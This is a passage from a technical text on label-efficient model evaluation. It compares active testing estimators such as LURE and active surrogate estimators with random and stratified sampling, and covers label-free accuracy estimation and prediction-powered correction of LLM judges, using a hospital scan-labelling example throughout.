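The difference is clearest for scans with noisy labels. Suppose specialists are evenly split on whether a certain kind of borderline scan shows disease. Another label on such a scan would barely improve the model, so some active-learning rules avoid these scans. A common one, BALD, scores points only by the uncertainty that more data could remove. Yet the model will be wrong on about half of the borderline scans whatever it predicts, and those errors are part of its risk. When Kossen and colleagues chose test points with a rule of this kind, it did worse than choosing them by the model's total uncertainty.

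Selection bias can partly offset overfitting during training, but it only distorts a test. Correcting it requires every scan to have some chance of selection, and rules such as uncertainty sampling give most scans none. Farquhar and colleagues suggest drawing a scan uniformly with a small probability and otherwise following the rule. This makes the estimate unbiased but can waste most of the labels. If the hospital draws uniformly 10% of the time, the top-ranked scan gets a weight close to zero, while any other scan gets a weight of about 10 when drawn. Nine labels in ten then barely affect the estimate, and the standard error is more than three times that of uniform sampling. A rule that spreads its probabilities smoothly over the pool avoids this problem.

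### Active surrogate estimators

LURE uses the surrogate only to choose points. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, also use it to calculate the result. Their estimator averages the surrogate's predicted losses over the whole pool:

R̂_ASE = (1/N) Σ E_π[ L(f(x_i), y) ], summed over i = 1 to N

The test labels affect this average only by improving the surrogate, so choosing test points becomes a kind of active learning for the surrogate. The 2022 paper's selection rule, XWED, favors points on which plausible versions of the surrogate disagree, and gives more weight to disagreements that would change the tested model's loss. In one experiment, the tested model was a digit classifier trained without any sevens. Sampling by expected loss chose sevens almost exclusively. XWED also started with sevens but moved on to other digits once the surrogate could predict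 the losses on sevens well.

This approach avoids several weaknesses of LURE. The tester can always label the highest-scoring point, because the estimate uses no selection probabilities. Better surrogate predictions improve the estimate for the entire pool, whereas a LURE weight from an early, badly chosen draw stays in the average. A few odd labels also distort the estimate less. If a specialist mislabels a scan on which both models were confidently right, LURE multiplies a large false loss by a large weight, while a good surrogate can partly offset the mistake.

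Errors in the surrogate carry over into the active surrogate estimate. Suppose the surrogate predicts a 20% error rate on the hospital's hard scans, but the true rate is 40%. The estimate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%, or 6.5%, instead of the true 8.5%. More labels help only if the surrogate learns from them. LURE with the same surrogate and the root-mean-square rule would still average 8.5%. Its standard error for 100 labels would be 2.5 points, almost the same as with a correct surrogate.

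Kossen and colleagues (2022) divide the method's error into three parts, which come from the limited size of the pool, the type of surrogate, and training the surrogate on limited data. At the start of the experiment with the missing sevens, the first two parts made up about 0.03% of the total, so nearly all the error came from training the surrogate on limited data.

The quality of the surrogate also explains why trials of the method gave different results. In one of the 2022 experiments, the surrogates were trained on 40,000 images that closely resembled the test images. The researchers kept these surrogates fixed, so the resulting estimates used no test labels, but they were still more accurate than LURE's estimates with up to 50 labels. A fixed surrogate gave poor results, however, on the digits with the missing sevens. Berrada and colleagues, whose surrogates were given only a few examples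 in a prompt, found LURE more reliable on most of their tasks. The hospital has few training labels and cannot be sure that its surrogate is good, so it should prefer LURE.

### Accuracies above 100%

Purificato and colleagues object that LURE can give an accuracy outside the range from 0 to 1. They consider a model that is right on all 500 points of a pool, of which the tester labels 450, and calculate that LURE would report an accuracy of 172%. They use an inverse-probability estimator instead:

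Â = (1/M) Σ A_m/(N·q_m), summed over m = 1 to M

where A_m is 1 if the model is right on the point chosen at draw m and 0 if it is wrong.

Their calculation is meant to describe uniform sampling, but it mistakenly sets the selection probability to 1/500 at every draw. After 449 draws, only 51 points remain, and a uniform draw chooses each with probability 1/51. With the correct probabilities, every LURE weight is 1 and the estimate is exactly 100%.

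The objection still holds for non-uniform sampling. Suppose the model is right on all four points of the small pool, and the tester again uses scores of 1, 1, 1 and 3. LURE's estimate of the accuracy is the average of the two weights, which is 83%, 94% or 150%, depending on the draws. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 100%, but a hospital could not publish an accuracy of 150%.

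The proposed replacement does not solve this problem. With the same four points, it gives 63%, 96% or 138%, and its mean is 87.5% instead of 100%. Purificato and colleagues' proof that it is unbiased assumes independent draws, which would require the tester to put each point back. Farquhar and colleagues had already pointed out that this simple weighting is biased without replacement. For 450 labels drawn uniformly from 500 points, the formula gives a perfect model an accuracy of only 55%, even with the correct probabilities. The shortfall would be less than one percentage point for 300 of the hospital's 20,000 scans, so it is easy to overlook in a large pool. The formula is also meant for random draws with known probabilities, but the selection strategies that Purificato and colleagues tested take the highest-scoring texts.

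The hospital has better ways to avoid impossible results. If its model is usually right, it can use LURE to estimate the error rate and subtract that from 100%. A perfect model makes no errors, so its estimated accuracy is always 100%. The hospital can also divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights, as Yilmaz and colleagues do. The result is a weighted average of zeros and ones, so it stays between 0 and 1, but it has a small bias that shrinks as the number of labels grows. In the original four-point example, where one point fails, dividing by the sum of the weights raises the mean of the LURE estimate from 0.25 to 0.29 and its typical error from 0.13 to 0.16.

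### Rules for running an active test

The most important safeguard is a minimum selection probability. Suppose the surrogate gives a scan one hundredth of the uniform probability, the scan is selected anyway, and the model is wrong on it. Its weight is about 100, so in a test with 300 labels that scan adds 33 percentage points to the estimated error rate. Kossen and colleagues never let a point's probability fall below about a fifth of the uniform one, which limits the weight to about 5 and the added error to 1.7 points. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues get the same protection by mixing the surrogate's probabilities with a small share of uniform sampling.

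Yilmaz and colleagues guard against overconfidence earlier, by replacing each predicted probability p with 0.9p + 0.05 before computing the scores. A scan with a predicted 99.9% probability of disease then counts as 94.9%, so the assumed chance of an error rises from 0.1% to about 5%.

The hospital should choose a surrogate of a different type from the tested model, or at least train several separate networks and average their predictions. It should record the probability of each scan when drawing it, and the order of the draws. The hospital needs these probabilities to compute the weights, and it cannot work them out from the labels alone once the surrogate has changed. It should also fix the number of labels beforehand, because the proof that LURE is unbiased does not cover a tester who stops when the estimate looks good.

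Finally, the hospital needs to know how precise its estimate is, although it will run the test only once. The usual formula for the standard error assumes independent draws, but in active testing each draw can depend on the earlier ones. Berrada and colleagues instead approximate the variance of the LURE estimate with the bootstrap. They draw M times at random, with replacement, from the M weighted losses, compute the average, and repeat this 1,000 times. They then use the variance of those averages. The method has no theoretical guarantee, because it does not account for the dependence between draws. In their experiments, their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, and the estimates were least reliable with fewer than 100 labels.

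## How much active testing saves, and when it fails

In the hospital example, which uses invented scans, stratified sampling with Neyman allocation saves a modest 23% of the labels that uniform sampling needs for the same precision. In published trials, active testing has sometimes saved more than three quarters of the labels and sometimes done worse than uniform sampling.

Most trials report the squared error of the estimated risk, which is easy to convert into labels. With uniform sampling, the expected squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels. Suppose active testing has r times the squared error of uniform sampling with the same number of labels, and its error falls at the same rate. For equal precision,

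labels needed with active testing = r × labels needed with uniform sampling

A 40% lower squared error therefore means 40% fewer labels for the same accuracy. With the same number of labels, the estimate is typically only 23% closer to the truth, because the typical error is the square root of the squared error.

### Savings in the main trials

In the first large trials, Kossen and colleagues tested image classifiers trained on 50,000 labelled pictures. Active testing needed about a quarter as many test labels as uniform sampling on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it needed about half. The surrogates were ensembles of networks trained on the same 50,000 pictures, which gave them a much better basis for predicting errors than the hospital's few hundred scans.

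The researchers also tried models trained on only 250 pictures. As described earlier, an overconfident network did worse than uniform sampling when it guided its own test. On handwritten digits, a Bayesian network, which is designed to give more trustworthy uncertainties, beat uniform sampling even when it guided its own test.

Berrada and colleagues applied active testing to language models. They tested two sizes of Llama 2, each with and without labelled examples in its prompt, on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. The surrogate's prompt usually contained 50 labelled examples. Active testing typically lowered the squared error by 25% to 50%, with a median of 32% across all combinations of task, model and budget up to 400 labels. At the median, about 272 actively chosen labels would therefore be as good as 400 random ones. With equal numbers of labels, the typical error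 before squaring would be 18% lower.

That median includes models that nobody would choose to use. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 was right on only 26% of a set of financial sentences without examples in its prompt, compared with 94% when it had them. Active testing saved most on the poor models. The table shows the results for the large model with examples, which was the most accurate on every task. The figures are calculated from the paper's results with 400 labels. Values below 1 mean that active testing was more accurate than uniform sampling.

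| Task | Relative squared error, Llama 2 7B surrogate | Llama 2 70B surrogate | Gemma 3 4B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial sentiment | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Film-review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.94 | 3.43 | 1.33 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 1.03 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Hate speech | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.03 |

Active testing beat random sampling in only seven of the 15 cases, and some of those leads could be due to chance. On the exam questions, 400 labels chosen with the largest surrogate gave about the same error as 290 random ones. Berrada and colleagues call this a graceful failure because the error still fell as labels were added, but a project would have wasted more than a quarter of its labels. One likely reason for the smaller savings is that a good model's remaining mistakes are hard for another model to predict. The hospital would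 be testing its best model, so it should expect results closer to this table than to the 32% median.

Savings have also been modest for models that write out their answers instead of choosing a label. Liu and colleagues tried two versions of LURE on four such benchmarks, with 100 labels each, and neither beat uniform sampling on any of them. They blame the very large weights that LURE gives to questions that the surrogate wrongly expected the tested model to get right. Their own method, the stratified design described in the previous section, avoids such weights and did save labels:

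| Benchmark | Uniform sampling | Stratified method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 labels | 144 | 28% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder academic questions) | 340 labels | 266 | 22% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 labels | 22 | 27% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 80 labels | 68 | 15% |

The average saving is 23%, the same as in the hospital's example. Dividing the labels differently among the strata could have improved it only slightly. On MMLU-Redux, the method's squared error averaged 83.7% of uniform sampling's, while an ideal allocation, based on the true spread of the losses in each stratum, would have given 82.8%. Proportional allocation gave 91.4%. A larger saving would require strata that separate the model's right and wrong answers more sharply.

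### Poor surrogates and wrong labels

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also tested a classifier on CIFAR-100, where Kossen and colleagues had halved the number of labels. This time uniform sampling was more accurate than LURE, both on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs with 200 classes. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues used a single small Bayesian network as the surrogate, and they suspect that its predicted losses tracked the true ones poorly. The two CIFAR-100 results show that the saving depends on both the model and the surrogate, so the hospital cannot look up an expected saving for its type of data.

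The worst result in the table above, on film reviews, has a different cause, which is wrong labels in the test pool. The tested model had a loss above 5 on 45 of the pool's 10,000 sentences, meaning that it gave the recorded label a probability below 0.7%. Berrada and colleagues found that 75% of these 45 labels were wrong. Removing the 45 sentences reduced the problem, and removing all 136 sentences with a loss above 3, two thirds of them mislabelled, solved it.

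Berrada and colleagues do not explain in detail how the wrong labels did so much damage, but the weights may explain it. The surrogate in this test was the model being tested, with the same examples in its prompt, so the model's own predictions guided the selection of sentences. The model was confident about the mislabelled sentences, and usually right, so active testing would rarely select them. The researchers kept every selection probability at or above a tenth of the uniform one, so a mislabelled sentence that was selected could have a weight of up to about 10.

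If all 45 sentences were at that minimum, about five in six tests with 400 labels would contain none of them. Those tests would miss at least 45 × 5/10,000, or 0.023, of an average loss of 0.18. In the other tests, each of these sentences would add at least 10 × 5/400, or 0.125, to the estimate. The estimate would usually be too low and occasionally far too high. A uniform sample of 400 would contain about two of the sentences on average, each adding little more than 0.01.

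The smaller Llama 2 surrogate avoided the failure, so a more capable surrogate is not always safer. The hospital could not use the researchers' remedy, because finding the high-loss points requires labels for the whole pool. It could limit the damage by measuring the error rate, which caps each loss at 1, and by setting a higher minimum probability of selecting each point, such as one-fifth of the uniform probability, the value Kossen and colleagues used.

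### Claims of larger savings

Purificato and colleagues tested eight selection strategies on 18 language datasets and report annotation reductions of "up to 95%" with an error of less than 1 percentage point. The 95% comes from one dataset, the IMDB film reviews, where their own strategy stopped after 50 labels from a budget of 1,000. Across all the datasets, they found only small differences between strategies, and none was best throughout. Their own strategy tended to be slightly ahead of uniform sampling at small budgets.

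An error below 1 point after 50 labels is also less impressive than it sounds. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, it will get 47 or 48 answers right in about half of all random samples of 50, which puts the estimate within 1 point. The margin of error at 95% confidence is still 6 points, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,800 random labels.

The paper's cost comparison has a similar weakness. At 2 cents a label, the reported cost of testing on the question-answering dataset QNLI fell from $500 to $10, a 50-fold saving. But labeling all 5,463 items in the QNLI test set would cost $109. $500 is the cost of labeling the 25,000 film reviews, so the two totals appear to be swapped. The real saving is 11-fold, and a random sample of 500 items would save just as much.

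The active strategies always select the highest-scoring texts, and the estimator's weights cannot correct for this. If the model is more accurate on the other texts, the estimate will be too low, and the weights can't be used to detect the error.

Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Testing*, report about 40% lower error than random sampling on multiple-choice questions. Uncertainty is hard to compare between questions with different answer options, so they turn each question into a true-or-false statement. They have GPT-4o rewrite the tested model's second most likely answer as a statement, then ask the tested model whether the statement is true. They use the probabilities the tested model assigns to "true" and "false" to choose which questions to label.

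The 40% is the reduction in squared error, averaged over three datasets and over budgets from 5% to 50% of each pool. It would mean 40% fewer labels, but only the best of nine selection rules achieved it. Seven of the nine did worse than random sampling on the same measure, and the worst had 47 times the error of random sampling. When the researchers skipped the conversion into statements on one medical dataset, all five rules they tried did worse than random sampling.

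Ten runs per dataset are also few for this comparison. If the errors are roughly normal, an average of ten squared errors has a standard error of about 45% of its value. Using several budgets helps only a little, because the larger samples in a run contain the smaller ones. The explanation for the winning rule is doubtful too. Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that it gives less weight to statements on which the model is deceptively confident. But the printed formula gives a statement a score of 2.3 if the model is 99% sure and 0.69 if it is undecided, so it favours statements on which the model is confident. That might help to find confident mistakes, but they don't give this as the reason.

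### When to stop labelling

Purificato and colleagues obtained their 95% with a rule for stopping early. After each label, they compute the plain and weighted accuracy on the chosen texts, and they stop when the two differ by less than 1 point. They prove that the two figures converge as the labels approach the whole pool, but not that the figures are close to the true accuracy whenever they are close to each other.

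The stopping rule can end testing after one label. This happens if the model gets the first text wrong, because both accuracies are then zero whatever the weight. It also happens with uniform sampling, because the first text has a weight of exactly 1 and so the two accuracies agree. Yet the paper reports that random sampling never met the rule on QNLI, which cannot happen with the correct weights.

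The hospital could choose the number of labels in advance, using the formulas given earlier. If it wants a chance to stop early, it can plan a few checks and use a higher confidence level at each. With four checks on a growing random sample, it would use 98.75% intervals instead of 95% ones. Each interval would then have about a 1.25% chance of missing the true error rate, so the chance that any of the four misses it is at most about 5%.

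For example, suppose the error rate must be below 15% and the model makes four errors on the first 100 scans. The 98.75% Wilson interval runs from about 1% to 12%, so the hospital can stop labeling. But planned checks require a wider interval each time. For a given margin of error, a 98.75% interval takes about 62% more labels than a 95% one, so planned checks save labels mainly when the model's error rate is likely to be far from the limit.

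### Estimating the error of a single test

The bootstrap method of Berrada and colleagues, described in the previous section, estimates the error of a single test. The paper says the method's 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, as mentioned earlier, but its detailed results put the figure at about 94%.

The 94% refers to most of the runs, once they had at least 100 labels. The paper gives 88% as an overall figure. The less reliable early stages and the runs where the method failed would explain why it is lower, although the paper does not reconcile the two. Both figures concern intervals for the mean squared error of the risk estimate. The hospital would want to know the chance that an interval around the estimated risk contains the true risk, which neither figure measures.

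Ashouritaklimi and colleagues supply an interval for the risk itself. It uses the separate estimates a_1 to a_M from the derivation of LURE, each of which estimates the pool's average loss from one draw:

s² = (1/M) Σ γ_m² (a_m − R̂)², summed over m = 1 to M

γ_m = N(N − M) / [(N − m)(N − m + 1)]

95% interval: R̂ ± 1.96 s/√M

If the hospital labelled 300 of its 20,000 scans, γ would stay between 0.985 and 1.015, so s would be almost exactly the standard deviation of the 300 estimates.

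The researchers prove that this interval becomes accurate as the sample and the pool grow, provided that the variance converges and no point's selection probability falls below a fixed fraction of its probability under uniform sampling. They do not show how many labels are enough. A sample that misses a few rare points with large weights tends to make the estimate too low and the interval too narrow. On the film reviews, a test that included none of the 45 sentences would have given no sign that any loss was missing.

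### Measuring success over many tests

The choice of error measure can decide whether active testing appears to work. Kossen et al., Berrada et al. and Ashouritaklimi et al. all plot the median squared error over many runs. The median describes a typical run well but is unaffected by how bad the worst runs are. Active testing can occasionally produce a large error when it samples a heavily weighted point, so the median can make it look safer than it is.

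*Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (Zhu, Wu and Xu, 2026) compares random sampling with an active method that groups the test points and updates a Bayesian estimate of the accuracy in each group. The active method does not use LURE and can be biased. Across ten datasets with three budgets each, one method did better on root-mean-square error and the other on a significance test for bias in 22 of 30 comparisons.

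With 80 labels on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries, the active method's typical error was 0.7 points, compared with 1.2 for random sampling. The method still clearly failed the bias test, because 100 runs were enough to detect even a very small bias. On CIFAR-100, the active method had a lower error than random sampling with 20 labels (8.9 points against 9.8), but its bias left it with a higher error with 80 labels (7.4 against 5.0).

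Zhu and colleagues propose to accept a method if its average result lies within a chosen tolerance ε of the truth:

|bias| + t·s/√K < ε

Here s is the standard deviation of the results between runs, K is the number of runs, and t is about 1.66 for 100 runs. A method with a trivial bias can pass this test, but so can one whose results vary widely. Over 100 runs, an unbiased method with a standard deviation of 10 points would pass with a tolerance of 2 points, because 1.66 × 10/√100 is 1.66. A single run of that method would miss the true value by more than 2 points 84% of the time.

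Zhu and colleagues' automatic choice of ε makes this worse because it adds t·s/√K to the tolerance, so the term cancels and only the bias matters. A hospital that will run one test would learn more from the root-mean-square error and the share of runs with a larger error than it can accept.

### When random sampling is the better choice

A random sample needs no surrogate, and the Wilson interval works well for a measured error rate even when the sample is fairly small. Wrong labels still distort the result, but all labels count equally. Evaluators can also use the same labels to measure the error rate for a group of patients, or the share of diseased scans that the model detects. An active sample can do this too, but it is most precise for the measure it was designed for.

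Random test labels are also easier to reuse. Suppose the hospital chose its scans by the root-mean-square rule, which needs 19% fewer labels than uniform sampling for the current model. A year later it wants to test a new model, trained without those scans, that is wrong on 8.5% of both easy and hard scans. The LURE weights would still give an unbiased estimate, but its variance would be about 12% higher than with a random sample of the same size, because the easy scans are under-represented. A rule that selected even fewer easy scans would increase the variance further.

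How much the saving is worth depends mainly on how long each label takes. To measure a 90% accuracy to within 5 points, the hospital needs 139 random labels, and a 23% saving would spare it 32 of them. If each label takes three and a half minutes, as with the lung studies described earlier, the specialist saves less than two hours, and building and checking a surrogate would probably take longer than that. If each takes two hours, as with the outlines of liver vessels, the specialists save 64 hours, which could easily justify building and checking the surrogate.

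Before committing to active testing, the hospital should use its validation labels to check whether the surrogate's scores predict the model's losses. Berrada and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two for several of their tests. It was 0.80 when active testing cut the squared error by 65%, and about zero when active testing gave no benefit. But active testing can fail even when the correlation is positive. The correlation was 0.29 in the failed test on film reviews, and 0.22 with the smaller surrogate that avoided the failure.

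Active testing is therefore worth considering when each label takes hours, the surrogate has passed such a check, and the hospital wants one figure for one model. Otherwise, random sampling is the better default. If the hospital can sort its scans into easy and hard ones with little effort, it can sample randomly from each group in proportion to the group's size. This saves about 14% of the labels in the invented example and doesn't require a surrogate or unequal weights.

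## Replacing some test labels with model predictions

Active testing changes which scans the specialist labels, but the specialist still supplies every label. Models can supply labels far more cheaply. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled comments for about a tenth of a cent each. Some researchers therefore try to estimate accuracy without any test labels. Others use a few trusted labels to correct many model-made ones.

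### Estimating accuracy from confidence or agreement

The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to average the model's confidence in its answers. If the hospital's model is well calibrated, it is right on 90% of the scans to which it gives 90% confidence, so its average confidence equals its accuracy. Calibration often fails on data unlike the training data. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is meant to allow for this. It uses labelled validation data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy on that data. If 84% of the predictions on new scans are above the same threshold, the estimated accuracy is 84%.

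Other methods train the same kind of model twice and count how often the two versions disagree. Suppose each version is wrong on 10% of the hospital's scans, and each scan has two possible labels. If the versions share half of their errors, they disagree on 10% of the scans, which matches the error rate. If they share 80% of their errors, they disagree on 4%. The hospital can't find out how many errors the versions share without labels.

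*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaEvaluator, which uses the past performance of other models to predict a new model's accuracy on unlabelled data. For each reference model, the researchers measure how much its internal representations of a dataset differ from those of its training data. They then train a small neural network to predict accuracy from these differences, using 30,000 sampled datasets on which the true accuracy is known. For a new model, they adjust a short list of numbers that describes the model, then apply the network to the unlabelled data.

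On data that differed from the models' training data, MetaEvaluator's estimates were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for image classifiers and 3.7 for models that turn questions into database queries. The best alternatives were off by more than 9 points. ATC was off by about 17.6 points, usually overestimating, and a method based on disagreement was off by about 15.

An average error of 3.7 points is still large for the hospital. If its model is right on 90% of scans, a random sample of about 42 labelled scans would give the same average error. MetaEvaluator's average error rose to 7.5 points when the reference pool contained fewer than a quarter of the types of model under test. A random sample of about ten labelled scans would do as well as that.

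MetaEvaluator also needs labelled reference data. Pham and colleagues generated nearly six million examples for under $1,000, partly by editing photographs and using a program to check that each one still showed the same object. The hospital would probably need a specialist to check whether an edited scan still showed the disease.

### Why unlabelled data are not enough

No label-free method can work without an assumption about how the new data differ from the old. Suppose 2,000 of the hospital's 20,000 scans show a faint shadow, and the model classes all 2,000 as diseased. In one possible archive, 95% of these patients have the disease. In another, the images and predictions are the same, but a harmless artefact causes many of the shadows and only 55% have the disease. The model's accuracy is 4 percentage points lower in the second archive. Any method that uses only the images and predictions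 gives the same estimate for both, so it is wrong by at least 2 points for one of them.

The hospital could close this gap with an assumption, for example that the disease has become more or less common but diseased and healthy scans look the same as before. Suppose the model flagged 80% of diseased scans and 5% of healthy ones in validation, and now flags 20% of the new scans. Under the assumption, the share with the disease is (0.20 − 0.05)/0.75, or 20%, and the model's accuracy is 92%. But if 10% of patients have the disease and a new scanner caused the extra flags, all on healthy scans, the accuracy is 86%. When Pham and colleagues used a method based on this assumption for five language models, its estimates were off by an average of 13.4 points.

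The same problem arises with LLM judges, which are large language models that grade outputs in place of people. These judges often give longer answers higher scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length without collecting any human scores helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality. On a set of machine-written summaries, the same correction made it harder to find the best ones, because people also gave longer summaries higher scores. Evaluators cannot tell from the judge's scores alone which situation applies.

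### Correcting a judge with trusted labels

A random sample of trusted labels can measure the judge's bias directly. Let h be 1 if the specialist's label shows that the hospital's model is right about a scan and 0 if it is wrong, and let g be the judge's score for the same answer. The model's accuracy is the average of h, which can be written as

average h = average g + average (h − g)

The judge can score every scan, so the hospital can calculate the first term over the whole pool of N scans. It estimates the second from the n scans that the specialist has labelled:

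θ̂ = (1/N) Σ g_i + (1/n) Σ (h_j − g_j)

The first sum runs over the pool and the second over the labelled sample. This estimator is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues named in 2023. Chaganty and colleagues had used an essentially equivalent method in 2018, but the automatic scores of the time improved efficiency by only about 10%.

Suppose the judge accepts 94% of the model's answers over the whole pool. On 300 scans chosen at random, the judge accepts 93% and the specialist accepts 88%. The judge's rate is 5 points too high on the sample, so we subtract 5 points from 94% to get a corrected estimate of 89%. This is 1 point above the specialist's 88% because the judge accepted a smaller share of answers on the sample than over the whole pool, which suggests that the sample was a little harder.

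The estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the judge is, because the judge's average bias appears in both terms and cancels. For right-or-wrong labels, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves this for every sample size. But the scans the specialist labels must be a random sample. If the hospital chose only scans that looked difficult, the correction would measure the judge's bias only on those scans.

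A bad judge can still make the estimate less precise. To prevent this, the hospital can give the judge's scores a weight λ:

θ̂_λ = h̄ + λ(ḡ_pool − ḡ_sample)

Here h̄ is the specialist's average, and the two ḡ terms are the judge's averages over the pool and the sample. A weight of 1 gives the earlier formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. When the pool is much larger than the sample, the variance is

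(σ_h² − 2λρσ_hσ_g + λ²σ_g²)/n

where σ_h and σ_g are the standard deviations of the two scores and ρ is their correlation. The variance is lowest at λ = ρσ_h/σ_g, where it equals (1 − ρ²)σ_h²/n. The specialist's labels alone give σ_h²/n, so the judge makes n labels worth n/(1 − ρ²).

At a correlation of 0.7, the hospital's 300 specialist labels give as precise an estimate as about 590 (300/0.51) would without the model's predictions. The table shows the equivalent of 300 labels for other judges, assuming the pool is large and the two scores have the same variance.

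| Correlation between judge and specialist | Judge's scores at full weight | Judge's scores at the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 214 labels | 330 labels |
| 0.5 | 300 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 500 | 588 |
| 0.9 | 1,500 | 1,579 |

The pool of 20,000 scans is not infinite, so the judge's average over it also has some sampling error. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses a formula that includes this:

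n_eff = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

It gives 580 labels for the hospital. With a pool of only 2,000 scans, the figure would be 514.

The same result gives the number of labels a judge saves. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of trusted labels needed falls by a fraction of about ρ². With a correlation ρ of 0.7, the hospital could measure a 90% accuracy to within 5 points using about 71 labels instead of 139. This 49% saving is about twice what stratified sampling saved in the earlier example.

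*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that scoring more outputs with the judge reduces the number of human reviews needed, but only down to a limit. To match the precision of 200 human reviews when ρ² is 0.7, an evaluator needs 100 human reviews if the judge scores 400 outputs, 65 if it scores 2,000, and at least 60 however many it scores.

### The twofold limit

A correlation of 0.7 is hard to reach. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

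The hospital's case shows where the limit comes from. Suppose the model and the judge each diagnose 90% of the scans correctly, and the judge accepts the model's answer when the two agree. The judge is most useful if the two never misread the same scan. Both are then right whenever they agree, so the only uncertainty is in the 20% of scans on which they disagree, where the model is right half the time. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without a judge, so each specialist label is as informative as 1.8 labels without a judge. This figure approaches 2 as the accuracy of both approaches 100%. At 90% accuracy, it falls to 1.25 if the model and the judge share half of their errors.

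In this example, the correlation cannot exceed 0.67 if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test. The hospital's figure of 590 labels therefore assumes a more accurate judge. If a judge misread 5% of the scans, and the model also misread half of those, the correlation would be about 0.72. If the hospital has such a judge, it should ask why it doesn't use the judge to read scans instead of the model, although the model may be smaller and therefore cheaper or faster to run.

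The proof assumes that the trusted scores mark each answer as right or wrong, that the evaluator chooses the labelled points uniformly at random, and that the judge agrees with the trusted scores at least half the time but no more often than the model is right. For judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference. The limit is higher if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes half as many could in theory make each label as useful as four.

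The limit also assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. This is true of diagnosis, where the judge also has to read the scan, but less true of tasks where mistakes are easy to see once made.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4's judgments never doubled the effective number of expert labels on a test of chatbot conversations. On multiple-choice exam questions, judges that gave a single answer exceeded the twofold limit only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities increased the gain, which slightly exceeded twofold for a model about 5% less accurate than its judge.

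### Savings in later trials

In recent trials, adding model predictions has mostly made each human label worth less than two labels used alone. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured how well automatic scores predict the differences that people see between translation systems. The best of 31 automatic metrics would save about 16% of the human labels for English to German, and the best of 30 would save about 14% for English to Russian. Even with these metrics, each human label is worth less than 1.2 labels used alone. The older metric BLEU would save only about 1%.

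Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, used a judge in a simpler way, only to sort outputs by score into ten groups for proportional stratified sampling. When people compared chatbot answers, each human label was worth 1.07 to 1.62 labels collected without stratification. When people checked whether a cited source supported an answer, each was worth up to about three. The larger gain is consistent with the exception for easy judging, because checking a given source is easier than finding both the answer and the source.

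After this grouping, even the best possible linear correction with the judge's scores, calculated from all the human labels, reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%. The two methods use the same information, so using both saves little more than grouping alone. Grouping may be the easier choice for the hospital because it needs no fitted weight and the judge's scores do not enter the final average.

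The number of groups should suit the number of labels. In one dataset with four types of task, ten groups per task left most groups with two of the 100 labels, and five groups gave a more accurate estimate. The hospital should also be careful about giving fewer labels to groups in which the judge seems certain. Liu, Zou and colleagues describe a system for which this rule cut the highest-scoring group from 25 labels to five, although people had rejected 23% of the answers in that group. The rule raised the squared error of the overall estimate by 72%.

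### Why high agreement does not replace the correction

An LLM judge can agree with people on most answers and still be useless. If the hospital's model is right on 90% of the scans, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the specialist 90% of the time, yet its scores contain no information about which answers are wrong. Researchers often check agreement on a small sample and then rely on the judge's scores alone, so they can miss this problem.

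An accurate judge can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose the judge labels 90% of the scans correctly, model A 92% and model B 94%, and both models are right wherever the judge is right. Model A then disagrees with the judge only on the 2% of scans where model A is right and the judge is wrong. Model B disagrees on 4% for the same reason. Measured against the judge's labels, model A would score 98% and model B 96%.

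Uncorrected scores also give false confidence. When Gao and colleagues used only an LLM judge's scores, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference between translation systems about 30% of the time. With the correction, the figure was close to 95%.

In simulations by Arawjo, tests on uncorrected judge scores often found nonexistent differences between systems. For several common measures of agreement on rating scales, this risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge produces narrow intervals, even when they are centred on a biased value.

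Using several LLM judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine LLMs was equivalent to only 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges and did no better than its best member. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

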